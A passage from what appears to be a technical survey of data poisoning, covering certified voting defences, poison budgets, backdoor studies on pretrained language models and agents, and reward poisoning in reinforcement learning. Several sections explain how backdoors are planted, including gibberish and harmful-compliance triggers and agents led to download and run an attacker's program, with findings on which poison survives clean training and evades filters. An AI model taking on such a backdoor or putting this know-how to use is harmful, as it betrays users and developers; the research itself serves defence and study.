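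This method certified that an attacker who altered up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset couldn't make an agent issue specified harmful tool calls. It also certified the stability of preference training over runs of 8 tokens. By these certificates, supervised fine-tuning was considerably more secure than direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Running many models for every token is slow. Training only part of each model reduces the delay but weakens the guarantee.

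None of this covers pretraining. A developer who wanted a vote to withstand 250 inserted documents, about the number that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, would need at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 11 trillion tokens in NIST's example among 500 models would leave 22 billion for each, enough for a model with about 1 billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. A vote among 500 such models would probably be far less capable than the single 520-billion-parameter model in NIST's example.

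### Whether certificates cover too few points to matter

Nine changed images are 0.018 per cent of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The backdoor attacks that Tran and colleagues studied used 250 or 500 images, so a certificate for nine doesn't cover them. A critic can reasonably conclude that the guarantee greatly reduces accuracy and protects only against very small attacks.

A certificate gives a minimum, and the same defence may withstand larger attacks in practice. Wang and Feizi planted backdoors in their ImageNet data and measured how often the trigger worked. With 32 poisoned photographs and a large patch as the trigger, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time against a single network and 23 per cent against a vote of sixteen networks, although the vote can certify at most eight changes. With 3,843 poisoned photographs and a one-pixel trigger, the vote reduced the success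 rate from 81 to 2 per cent. They explain that each model in the vote receives only a few poisoned examples, which may be too few for it to learn the trigger, even though the poisoned percentage is the same.

However, with the large patch and 384 poisoned photographs, the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The attacks were also simple and not designed to defeat a vote, and the vote of sixteen had lost almost two thirds of its ordinary accuracy. Ghitu and Wicker report a similar benefit for language models, where voting reduced the success of backdoor attacks from 40–48 per cent to below 6 per cent. This is useful evidence, but only about known attacks.

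Another reply is that a small budget can be realistic when each change is hard for the attacker to make. A certificate against 392 flipped labels is useful if trusted equipment takes the photographs and one careless or dishonest annotator labels a few hundred of them. A developer who can tie messages to accounts could also assign all of an account's messages to the same voting model, so that the certificate would count accounts instead of messages. For text from the open web, where an attacker can easily publish many pages, the critic is right about the certificates that exist today.

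Larger certificates would also limit what a filter can learn from rare honest data. Suppose a filter's training set contains 20 genuine lottery messages, and its answer on the next one is certified against 34 deletions. The filter would give the same answer if all 20 messages were removed, so they can't have determined it. Differential privacy has the same effect. If ε′ is 0.1 and a filter trained without any lottery messages would recognise one 10 per cent of the time, replacing five other training messages with lottery messages can raise that figure to at most 16.5 per cent. A defender who wants the filter to learn from five honest messages has to accept that it could also learn from five planted ones.

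## How many poisoned points are enough

Researchers state a poison budget either as a percentage of the training set or as a number of points. The two are interchangeable for a dataset of fixed size, but developers train larger models on more data, and an attacker's resources don't automatically grow with the dataset. An attacker who gets 1,000 web pages into a collection of 10 million controls 0.01 per cent of it. If the developer later collects a billion pages, the same 1,000 make up only 0.0001 per cent. Depending on the type of attack, this can weaken it a hundredfold or hardly at all.

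### Percentages and counts

An attacker who wants to shift an average by a given amount must control a certain percentage of the data. If the product in the earlier ratings example had a hundred times as many honest ratings, the attacker would have to write a hundred times as many false ones for the same effect.

A backdoor is different because honest data hardly ever contains the trigger. If the spam filter described earlier had a hundred times as many honest messages, it would have far more evidence about a rare word, so an attacker would need far more messages to change that word's score. But a made-up word would still appear in no honest messages, so the same few planted messages would determine its score.

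A percentage can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a developer proves that a filter leaves at most 0.001 per cent poison in 260 billion tokens of text. That still allows 2.6 million poisoned tokens, or about 1,500 documents of 1,680 tokens each. The guarantee is useful against an attacker who wants to lower the model's general quality, but not against one who can plant a backdoor with 250 documents. A count can also mislead when the dataset is large. A certificate against 50 changed points covers 5 per cent of a dataset of 1,000 but a negligible share of 100 million. An attacker who wants to shift an average in the larger dataset would use far more than 50.

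Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied the loss of general quality in poisoned models. They pretrained language models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and compared each with a clean model of the same design and training schedule. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cε^a, where ε is the contamination rate and C and a are fitted constants. Both constants changed with model size and training length.

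The exponent a determines how much a developer gains by removing some of the poison. If a is 2, halving the contamination rate removes three quarters of the damage, but if a is 0.5, it removes only 29 per cent. Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum generally gives an exponent of 2. The poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and close to a minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. The exponents they measured weren't whole numbers, so this explanation is incomplete.

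### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to answer a question correctly, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned points in a dataset of N. If n is 1,000 and N is a million, the limit is on the order of 1,000 points, or 0.1 per cent. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 points contains one poisoned point on average, so the learner often won't get the 1,000 clean points it needs.

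The formal conjecture treats each input separately. For a given input, n is the smallest number of clean points from which some learner gives the answer most likely to be correct with at least a fixed probability. The attacker knows the true distribution and can insert and remove points. According to the conjecture, the attacker can reduce any learner's probability of giving the correct answer to chance level with an average of at most a constant times N/n changes. The constant is unspecified, so the conjecture describes how the number of changes grows but not its exact size. That number can also differ between inputs. A handwritten 1 is usually easier to learn than an 8, so making a classifier mislabel a 1 should take more changes.

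The paper proves the relation for a pure memorisation task, with m equally common inputs whose answers give no information about one another. Suppose there are 10,000 such facts and a million training points, so each fact appears about 100 times. A learner with 10,000 clean points has a 63 per cent chance of having seen any given fact, so n is around 10,000 and N/n is around 100. If an attacker replaces 50 of a fact's 100 copies with copies of one false answer, the learner sees the true and false answers equally often. Each replacement counts as two changes, so the attack takes 100 changes, about N/n.

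The conjectured relation seems less reliable when a learner has to average many weak clues than when a few examples are enough. For classes that follow bell curves, the paper proves only a lower limit on n, and the true number can be much larger. Suppose measurements have a standard deviation of 1, and the learner has to decide whether their true average is 0.01 or −0.01. With about 10,000 clean points, it is right 84 per cent of the time, so N/n is about 100 for a dataset of a million. But a learner that used the median would withstand nearly 4,000 replaced points, and the gap grows as the two possible averages get closer.

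It also suggests strengthening partition voting by reducing the data each model needs, so that more models can vote. In the paper's experiments, the researchers trained the voting models on automatically altered copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, each model then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, and the vote withstood about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, each model needed a quarter to a third as much data, and the vote withstood more than three times as many changes.

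### Rare truths and rare falsehoods

Efficient learning can make a vote more secure, but it can also let a few planted points teach a system something false, as in the lottery example. Which effect it has depends on how much honest data there is about the question.

Suppose that h honest documents state a fact and that a learner needs to see c of them to learn it. A random sample has to include about n = cN/h documents to contain c of them, so N/n is about h/c. By the conjecture's reasoning, an attacker needs on the order of h/c changes to suppress the fact, so a learner that needs fewer documents is harder to mislead. If 1,000 honest documents state the fact, the attacker needs about 200 changes when c is 5 and about 1,000 when c is 1.

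For a false claim that no honest document addresses, h is zero and the attacker only has to supply c documents. That means five documents when c is 5 and one when c is 1, so the more efficient learner is now easier to mislead. A developer could raise c to 20, but the system would then fail to learn any truth that appears in fewer than 20 documents. If a truth appears in ten documents, an attacker can suppress it with on the order of two changes when c is 5, and the system never learns it when c is 20.

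Halder and colleagues analyse a continuous version of this trade-off, in which rare, large values carry some of the useful information. The defender limits every value to a cap τ. A low cap discards information from the honest data, while a high one gives each poisoned point more influence. In a simple case, the chance that an honest value exceeds u falls as 1/u² and the attacker places the poison at the cap. Ignoring constants, the error is then

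1/τ + ετ

where the first term comes from shortening the honest values and the second from the poison. With 1 per cent contamination, a cap of 2 gives an error of 0.52, a cap of 100 gives 1.01, and the best cap, 10, gives 0.2. The smallest possible error is proportional to √ε, as in the earlier limit for honest data of known variance. The excess loss grows with the square of the error, so it is proportional to ε instead of ε². At 1 per cent contamination, that makes it about 100 times as large as in the smooth case, again ignoring constants.

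More generally, if the chance of exceeding u falls as u^(−q), the exponent is 2 − 2/q when data is plentiful. As q increases, extreme values become rarer and the exponent approaches 2. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of training points, the exponent is q/(q + 2), which is 0.5 in the example, so a small amount of poison does even more damage. Halder and colleagues confirmed these exponents in simulations of their simplified model. They suggest that a similar mechanism could explain the exponents of real language models, but this relies on an assumption about the shape of the loss during pretraining.

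### Pretraining with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents

Earlier experiments on poisoned pretraining fixed the poisoned percentage, often at 0.1 per cent, which means an attacker has to supply more text as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead fixed the number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. They tested each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in turn, placed at random positions, and repeated each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

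The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the perplexity of the model's output rose when they added the trigger to a prompt, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's data and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not clearly protect it.

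Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Starting from a half-trained public model, they varied the poisoned share between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. However, packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each one less effective. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, in which case the count is only part of the explanation.

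These results are consistent with theoretical work showing that a defence exists whenever the poisoned share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues used ordinary training, which has no such defence. If the honest documents were as long as the poisoned ones, their largest model trained on about 155 million documents, of which one in 620,000 was poisoned. With its unknown constant set to 1, the lethal dose conjecture implies that some defence might withstand 250 poisoned documents on any question that a learner can answer from fewer than 620,000 clean ones.

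A filter would have to be very accurate to protect the training data. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the clean documents, it would delete 155,000 of them while searching for 250 poisoned ones. If an attacker planted 2,500 poisoned documents, the filter would have to catch 96 per cent of them to leave only 100.

### Fine-tuning and further clean training

In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the dataset. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a formula in which this number grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. For an 80 per cent success rate, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples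 among 1,000 and 34 among 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit equally well.

They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent at all three dataset sizes, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls the size of the training steps, mattered much more than the dataset size. With 1,000 examples in total, raising it sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold measured with one training procedure holds for another.

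Further pretraining on clean data after the attack gradually weakened the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Souly and colleagues ran this clean training for at least 1,700 steps in three cases where the attack had reached almost 100 per cent success. The backdoor faded at a different rate in each, and three cases were too few to explain why. In a separate test, the attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took more steps than the last.

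Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. After 2,000 examples of questions in German with answers in English, the success rate was close to zero. The examples didn't include the trigger, but whoever chose them had to know that the backdoor involved answering in German. (In fine-tuning, too, later clean examples could largely remove a backdoor planted at the start.)

The figure of 250 documents comes mainly from tests of a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish, and may not apply to other behaviours. Gibberish is probably easy to learn, since almost any nonsense counts as success. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that disables refusals can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse, because a model without safety training readily continues harmful text. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex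 behaviours need more documents and whether such backdoors survive realistic post-training.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* addresses both questions. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands, using supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with a verifier, all on clean data. The attacker wanted the finished agent to run a particular command that would download and execute the attacker's program. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text, or about 100 million tokens.

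They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant in something the agent reads. The other was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request without further action by the attacker.

For each of about 1,000 prompts, the researchers generated 32 responses and counted the attack as successful if at least one contained the attacker's command. They chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and an attacker may need only one success. This gives much higher success rates than counting a single response. If an agent included the command in 2 per cent of its responses to every prompt, the attack would succeed on 1 − 0.98³², or 48 per cent, of prompts.

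The table gives average success rates after all the clean training, over three training runs for each model and trigger.

| Parameters | Ordinary-text trigger, one attempt | Ordinary-text trigger, 32 attempts | Rare-string trigger, one attempt | Rare-string trigger, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

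A few prompts account for most of the successes. If the largest model had run the command with the same 1.8 per cent probability on every prompt with the rare string, at least one of 32 attempts would have succeeded on 44 per cent of prompts, but this happened on only 10.5 per cent. An attacker who can only repeat an unfavourable prompt therefore gains little from extra attempts.

Results also varied a good deal between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary-text trigger, the three runs ranged from 24 to 84 per cent over 32 attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the range was 88 to 97 per cent.

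The researchers tested the two triggers on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in results. The ordinary-text triggers appeared in requests to set something up, which could naturally involve downloading a program. The tasks for the rare string excluded requests to download or install anything. Models pretrained on clean text never gave the attacker's command in either test, so the tasks alone didn't produce the attack.

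Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end of post-training. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never gave the command without a trigger.

Poison written as ordinary prose worked better in most configurations than poison formatted as a conversation with an agent. In the largest model, the ordinary-text trigger succeeded on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the poison was prose and 3.2 per cent when it was transcripts. For the rare-string trigger, the figures were 10.5 per cent and zero. A filter that removes only planted conversations would therefore miss the more effective poison. The researchers suggest, though they didn't test this directly, that prose gives the model a general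 belief that it can apply in a new format, whereas later training easily overwrites a pattern learned from transcripts.

### Comparing the two studies

The researchers also tested lower poison rates on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger. Over 32 attempts, the success rate was 20.0 per cent at 0.1 per cent poison, 0.8 per cent at 0.01 per cent and 1.4 per cent at 0.0005 per cent. They trained only one model at each rate and attribute the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. That rate amounts to about 500,000 poisoned tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used, but the outcomes were very different.

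| | Souly and colleagues, largest model | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 4 billion |
| Poisoned documents | 250 | 2,500 |
| Poisoned tokens | About 420,000 | About 500,000 |
| Share of the training text | 0.00016% | 0.0005% |
| Behaviour | Gibberish | One particular command |
| When tested | After pretraining | After clean post-training |
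| Result | Clear success in all runs | Success on 1.4% of prompts over 32 attempts |

In a single attempt, the agent gave the command in 0.07 per cent of responses, or about 22 of 32,000. This is still evidence of a backdoor, since the agent never gave the command on the same tasks without the trigger. With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers. Therefore, 250 documents is not a general threshold for backdoors.

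The comparison can't show why the agent attack was so much weaker at this budget. That attack required an exact command, had to survive later training and used documents about an eighth as long. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

The number of documents didn't reliably predict success in the agent study either. Three runs used the rare-string trigger and 50,000 poisoned documents, each with a different size of model and about 25 tokens of text per parameter. The success rate over 32 attempts was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. The middle model's rate was higher than in any of its three main runs, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. With one run per condition, chance may explain much of this, but the results don't support a constant threshold for this attack.

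### What the results imply for larger models

Souly and colleagues provide good evidence that, for a simple backdoor, more clean data doesn't protect a larger model. They tested this over a roughly twentyfold range of model and dataset sizes. The 11-trillion-token dataset in NIST's example is about 42 times as large as their largest. If 250 documents were also enough to poison a model trained on that dataset, they would make up about 0.000004 per cent of the text, but neither study tested a dataset of that size.

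In the main agent experiments, all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison. The rise in success from 13.1 to 92.7 per cent therefore suggests that larger models learned or retained this backdoor better. It doesn't show that an attacker with a fixed number of documents has the same advantage. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of 11 trillion tokens would take 11 billion tokens, or about 55 million documents of the length used in the study. The runs with 2,500 documents are closer to what an outsider might manage, but their success rates were too low to establish a trend with model size.

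The researchers expect models much larger than theirs to be at least as vulnerable. Their results and those of Souly and colleagues make this plausible, although the largest models tested had only 4 billion and 13 billion parameters, respectively. They note that many developers now add a stage after pretraining that gives more weight to high-quality text, and that nobody knows how this affects backdoors. It might weaken a backdoor, as further clean pretraining did for Souly and colleagues, or strengthen it if poisoned documents pass the quality filter.

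## What a poisoned point is in reinforcement learning

A spam filter doesn't affect which messages people send, so its true distribution can simply be the mail that people receive. But a reinforcement-learning agent's actions partly determine what data it sees. A warehouse robot that turns left at the door records different aisles from one that turns right, and both sets of records are accurate. If the true distribution were the states that one policy visits, any change of policy would produce data from outside it.

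In reinforcement learning, the true distribution has two fixed parts. One is the probability that the real environment moves to each possible next state from a given state and action, and the other is the reward the developer intends for that state and action. A record of one step (state, action, reward, next state) is true if its reward and next state came from this process, whoever chose the action. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) likewise uses a single "nominal" environment for every honest run, while an attacker can substitute any environment in a corrupted run. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lets an unknown experimenter choose the states and actions in any fixed proportions, as long as the honest rewards and next states are real.

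By this definition, a clumsy operator's runs are true data, and so is the record of a rare move that earned an unusually high reward. But genuine records can still mislead a learner. If an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, its average reward is 1. An attacker who submits only the successful runs makes the average appear to be 10, even though every run really happened. This is similar to planting many copies of a true message, but here the attacker distorts how often each outcome follows a given state and action.

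A reward can also be false without an attacker. If a sensor counts dropped parcels as delivered, the recorded reward differs from the intended one. A few such errors count towards the limit on corrupted data that a defence can tolerate, as careless labels do, but if the sensor makes the mistake in every run, the errors exceed any small limit.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker has more ways to interfere with an agent than with a classifier. Zhu lists attacks on the reward, the action, the agent's perception of the state, and the state itself, and notes that an attacker can combine them. The table applies these attacks and two broader kinds of corruption to the warehouse robot.

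| What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Reward | The log gives 2 for a parcel that earned 10 |
| Transition | The log shows the robot back at the door after it drove to the aisle |
| Action | The robot chooses to drive on, but the attacker makes it stop |
| Perceived state | A false sensor reading tells the robot that it is at the door |
| Whole trajectory | The attacker submits a run that never took place |
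| Environment | The attacker blocks the back aisle while the robot is collecting data |

In the last case, the log can be perfectly accurate and still be poisoned, because it describes an environment the robot won't face later.

How to count the attacker's budget depends on when the attack happens. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) count changed trajectories if the attacker interferes during data collection, because one forced turn can alter everything the robot does afterwards. If the attacker edits the stored data, later steps stay the same, so they count changed transitions (single steps).

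The share of transitions an attacker alters can differ greatly from the share of trajectories altered. In a dataset of 100 trajectories with 100 transitions each, an attacker who edits one transition in every trajectory changes 1 per cent of the transitions but all of the trajectories. An attacker who replaces one whole trajectory changes 1 per cent of both. A guarantee against five altered trajectories covers up to 500 altered transitions if they are all in the same five trajectories, but not six altered transitions in six different trajectories.

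### Twenty records out of 10,000

Suppose a robot's log contains 10,000 steps, and in 20 of them the robot collects a parcel in a distant storeroom for a reward of 10. An attacker changes the reward to 0 in all 20 records. These records are only 0.2 per cent of the data, but they are the only evidence about that action in that state, so the log contains no correct reward to compare them with.

The error spreads backwards, as it did from the back aisle to the door in the first robot example. With the same discount of 0.9 per step, the storeroom parcel is worth 10 × 0.9ᵏ to a robot k steps away. Elsewhere in the warehouse, the robot can always pick up a nearby parcel worth 4. With clean data, it learns to head for the storeroom from up to eight steps away, since the storeroom parcel is still worth 4.3 at eight steps. With the poisoned data, it learns to take the nearby parcel in all of those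 places, even though the attacker changed no records from them.

An attacker can also make a worthless action look good. If 20 false records show a reward of 20 for an action that earns nothing, the robot will travel up to 15 steps to take it. The learner values each state by its best action, so one overrated action is enough to raise a state's value. An underrated action lowers that value only if it was the best one.

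Using a robust average for each action helps only a little. The median of the 20 rewards withstands a few false ones, but the attacker can control it by changing 11, or 0.11 per cent of the dataset. A state-action pair with 20 records isn't necessarily unusual, because if the log covers 500 pairs, each has 20 records on average.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that the choice of records matters. In a short technical report, *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025) reduced a simulated walking robot's score from 3,718 to 681 by concentrating changes on influential records. Random noise reduced it only to 3,152.

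### Unavoidable loss in offline learning

Zhang and colleagues used this kind of example to prove a theorem about linear environments. In a linear environment, d numbers called features describe each state-action pair, and the expected reward and the probabilities of the next states are linear functions of the features. A table of states and actions is a special case in which d equals the number of pairs. Under the strong contamination model, the attacker can replace a fraction ε of the records. Each run has H steps, and each step has an average reward between 0 and 1.

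By the theorem, for any fixed way of collecting the data, no algorithm can guarantee a probability above 1/4, in every such environment, of finding a policy whose total reward is less than about dHε below the best possible. This is true even if the attacker changes only rewards and chooses the changes before seeing the data.

The proof uses the pair with the fewest records. With 100 pairs and 10,000 records, at least one pair has no more than 100 records. An attacker with an ε of 0.1 per cent can change ten of them, which can raise the pair's average by 0.1 if rewards are 0 or 1. Suppose this pair's average in the data is 0.05 higher than an alternative's. The data may be clean, in which case the pair is better by 0.05, or the attacker may have raised its average by 0.1, in which case it is worse by 0.05. Whichever explanation the learner believes, it loses 0.05 per step if the other is true,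 or 0.5 if it faces the same choice ten times.

If there were 200 pairs, the rarest would have at most 50 records, and the same ten changes would raise its average by 0.2. The loss therefore grows with the number of pairs, d. Once d reaches 1/ε, which is 500 pairs at a contamination rate of 0.2 per cent, the attacker can control all the evidence about one pair. Collecting more data doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same.

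This differs from the robust estimates of a mean described earlier, whose error from poisoning doesn't grow with the number of measurements. Zhang and colleagues explain that the learner has to solve a separate estimation problem for each pair, while the attacker can use the whole budget on one pair. Mistakes on a rare kind of message hardly affect a spam filter's average accuracy, because a kind that makes up 0.2 per cent of its training mail usually makes up about 0.2 per cent of its later mail. An agent that overrates a rare action, however, may choose it at every opportunity.

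A later analysis, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023), reaches a similar result with a different measure of corruption. In linear environments, a total corruption of ζ across n records adds a loss of order dζ/n. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm can remove the dependence on d in the worst case.

### Why the learner may need to know the contamination rate

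Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the limit. It works backwards from the last step of a run:

1. Divide the records at random into H groups, one for each step.
2. For the current step, use a robust form of linear regression to predict the reward plus the value of the next state.
3. If the data covers some actions poorly, subtract a penalty that is larger for actions with less evidence.
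4. Choose the action with the highest remaining estimate in each state, then move to the step before.

If the data covers every direction in the space of features, the algorithm doesn't need the penalty. It also doesn't need to know the contamination rate, as long as the regression method doesn't. For rewards with modest noise, the loss from poisoning is at most of order H³ε/ξ, where ξ measures coverage. For a simple table, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the records. In the 20-record example it is 0.002, so the guarantee is useless if ε exceeds 0.2 per cent. With the best possible coverage, the bound is about H³dε, which is still H² times the lower limit.

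When coverage is poor, the algorithm needs ε to set the penalty. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limitation extends beyond their own method. Suppose 20 of 10,000 records show action A with a reward of 1 every time, and the rest show action B with an average reward of 0.5. A is the better action if the data is clean, but its true reward may be 0 if an attacker controls 0.2 per cent of the data. A learner that succeeds on every clean dataset of this kind has to choose A, so it loses 0.5 per step if the records for A are false.

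Without full coverage, a learner that doesn't know whether an attack has taken place can't both approach the best covered policy on all clean datasets as the data grows and withstand poisoning. This is true even if the learner knows what ε would be in an attack.

A learner that assumes an ε of 0.2 per cent can avoid the false records by choosing B, but it then loses 0.5 per step if A is better. The guarantee for poorly covered data limits how much worse the learner can do than any chosen policy. This limit grows with √(κε), where κ is the largest ratio of how often that policy uses a state-action pair to how often the pair appears in the data. For a policy that always chooses A, κ is 500 and √(κε) is 1, so the limit is too loose to be useful. For one that always chooses B, κ is about 1 and √(κε) is about 0.045. The learner is therefore protected against doing much worse than well-recorded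 behaviour, but it is not guaranteed to learn from the rare records.

An online learner can settle the question by trying A. If it tries each action 5,000 times and the attacker can alter 20 of the 10,000 new records, the attacker can shift A's average by only 0.004. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues concluded that robust offline learning is strictly harder than online learning. But this solution works only if trying A is affordable and safe, and developers often use offline learning because it isn't.

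### Learning online during an attack

In online learning, an attack on the early runs can affect which data the agent collects later. Lykouris and colleagues studied an attacker who sees the learner's policy before each run and decides whether to corrupt it. They measured regret, the total reward the learner misses by not using the best policy in each run. The learner doesn't know C, the number of corrupted runs. The model also covers unplanned outliers, such as patients in a clinical trial who don't follow their prescriptions.

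Many exploration methods try the action that could plausibly have the highest value, so a few false rewards can steer them towards the wrong actions or away from the right ones. One alternative is to choose at random among all the actions that the evidence hasn't ruled out, but this explores too slowly in a long task. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a random policy reaches it about once in a million runs.

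The method of Lykouris and colleagues trains several learners on different shares of the data, with each learner receiving roughly half as many runs as the one before. If 64 runs are corrupted, the learner that receives about one run in 64 will receive only about one of them. That learner is slow but reliable, and its estimates limit which actions the faster learners may choose. The method also switches between the learners' policies during a run, so the slower learners gather evidence about the states the faster ones reach.

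For a table with S states and A actions, the regret over T steps is at most of order C√(SAT), plus terms that grow with C² but not with T, where C is the number of corrupted runs. This ignores logarithms and powers of the run length H. Some loss is unavoidable, because the learner can lose the whole reward of H in each corrupted run. If C stays fixed, the average regret per step approaches zero as training continues. But if training becomes a hundred times longer, C can grow only about tenfold before the bound on average regret gets worse, so the share of corrupted runs must fall to a tenth of what it was. The bound therefore doesn't protect a learner against an attacker who always controls 1 per cent of the runs.

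*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives a regret bound for tabular environments. In this bound, the corruption adds to the ordinary regret instead of multiplying it. The bound also depends on how much the attacker changes the rewards and transitions, so slight changes count for less than the same number of large ones. But Lykouris and colleagues note that this approach is computationally inefficient and doesn't appear to extend to linear environments.

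Zhu describes filtered policy gradient as a defense against an attacker who controls a constant share of the runs. Policy-gradient methods estimate how a small change to the policy would affect its reward and adjust the policy accordingly. The filtered version makes this estimate with robust regression. When a fraction ε of runs is corrupted, the bound on the policy's loss is of order ε^(1/4), so halving the bound requires reducing ε to a sixteenth of its value. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier guarantees against a constant share of corruption relied on a policy that already explores widely enough.

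In Zhu's example, a simulated cheetah earns rewards by running forwards. The attacker multiplied every reward by −100 in 1 per cent of the runs. A standard learning algorithm then trained the cheetah to run backwards, while the filtered method still trained it to run forwards. Corrupting 1 per cent of the runs is enough because, if all runs would otherwise earn the same reward, the new average is 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 times the original, so running forwards appears slightly harmful. Clipping rewards would weaken this attack, but false rewards of ordinary size would still get through.

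### When reward poisoning is possible at low cost

The theorems above bound the damage that a given amount of corruption can do. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) study when an attacker can force an online learner to follow a chosen policy by changing only its rewards. They call an environment attackable if, for any learner whose average regret approaches zero, the attacker can make it follow the chosen policy in nearly all runs with changes whose total size grows more slowly than the number of runs.

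For linear environments, they give a test that a computer can solve as a convex optimisation problem. It searches for alternative rewards that satisfy three conditions:

1. In every state that the chosen policy visits, its action is better than all others by some margin.
2. The rewards for the chosen policy's own actions stay the same.
3. The alternative rewards are still linear in the features and stay within a fixed limit.

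The environment is attackable for that policy exactly when the largest possible margin is positive. The second condition limits how much the attacker changes, because there is nothing to change once the learner follows the chosen policy.

A small example shows why some environments are not attackable. Suppose there is one state, and a single feature describes each action, with value 0.5 for the action the attacker wants and 1 for the other. The reward is 0.8 times the feature, so the two rewards are 0.4 and 0.8. The attacker has to leave the 0.4 unchanged, which fixes the multiplier at 0.8 and therefore the other reward at 0.8. The attacker cannot make the desired action better using rewards of the required form. If each action had its own parameter, the attacker could lower the other reward to 0, and the environment would be attackable.

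Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their prediction on three simulated control tasks, which they converted into approximately linear environments. For each prediction, vulnerable or robust, they produced 100 environments and ran attacks for up to 20,000 episodes. In the environments predicted to be vulnerable, the learner adopted the attacker's goal in 97 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the task. In those predicted to be robust, the learner did not adopt it in 88 to 93 per cent of cases.

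The same control task could also come out as vulnerable in one conversion and robust in another because the learned features differed, so the researchers warn that the result may not hold for the original, nonlinear task. Even in an exactly linear environment, "robust" means only that at least one standard learner can't be forced to follow one particular policy by an attacker whose total tampering grows more slowly than the length of training. The result doesn't rule out an attack by someone who controls a constant share of the runs, because the amount they can tamper grows as fast as training does.

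### Certificates for a policy's actions

The general theorems don't give a developer a number for how much poisoning a policy trained on a particular dataset can withstand. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first certificates against general poisoning in offline reinforcement learning. It adapted partition voting so that separately trained policies vote on every action and the certificate is measured in whole trajectories. If the policies vote 35 to 10 for braking over accelerating, for example, adding or removing up to 12 trajectories can't change the result.

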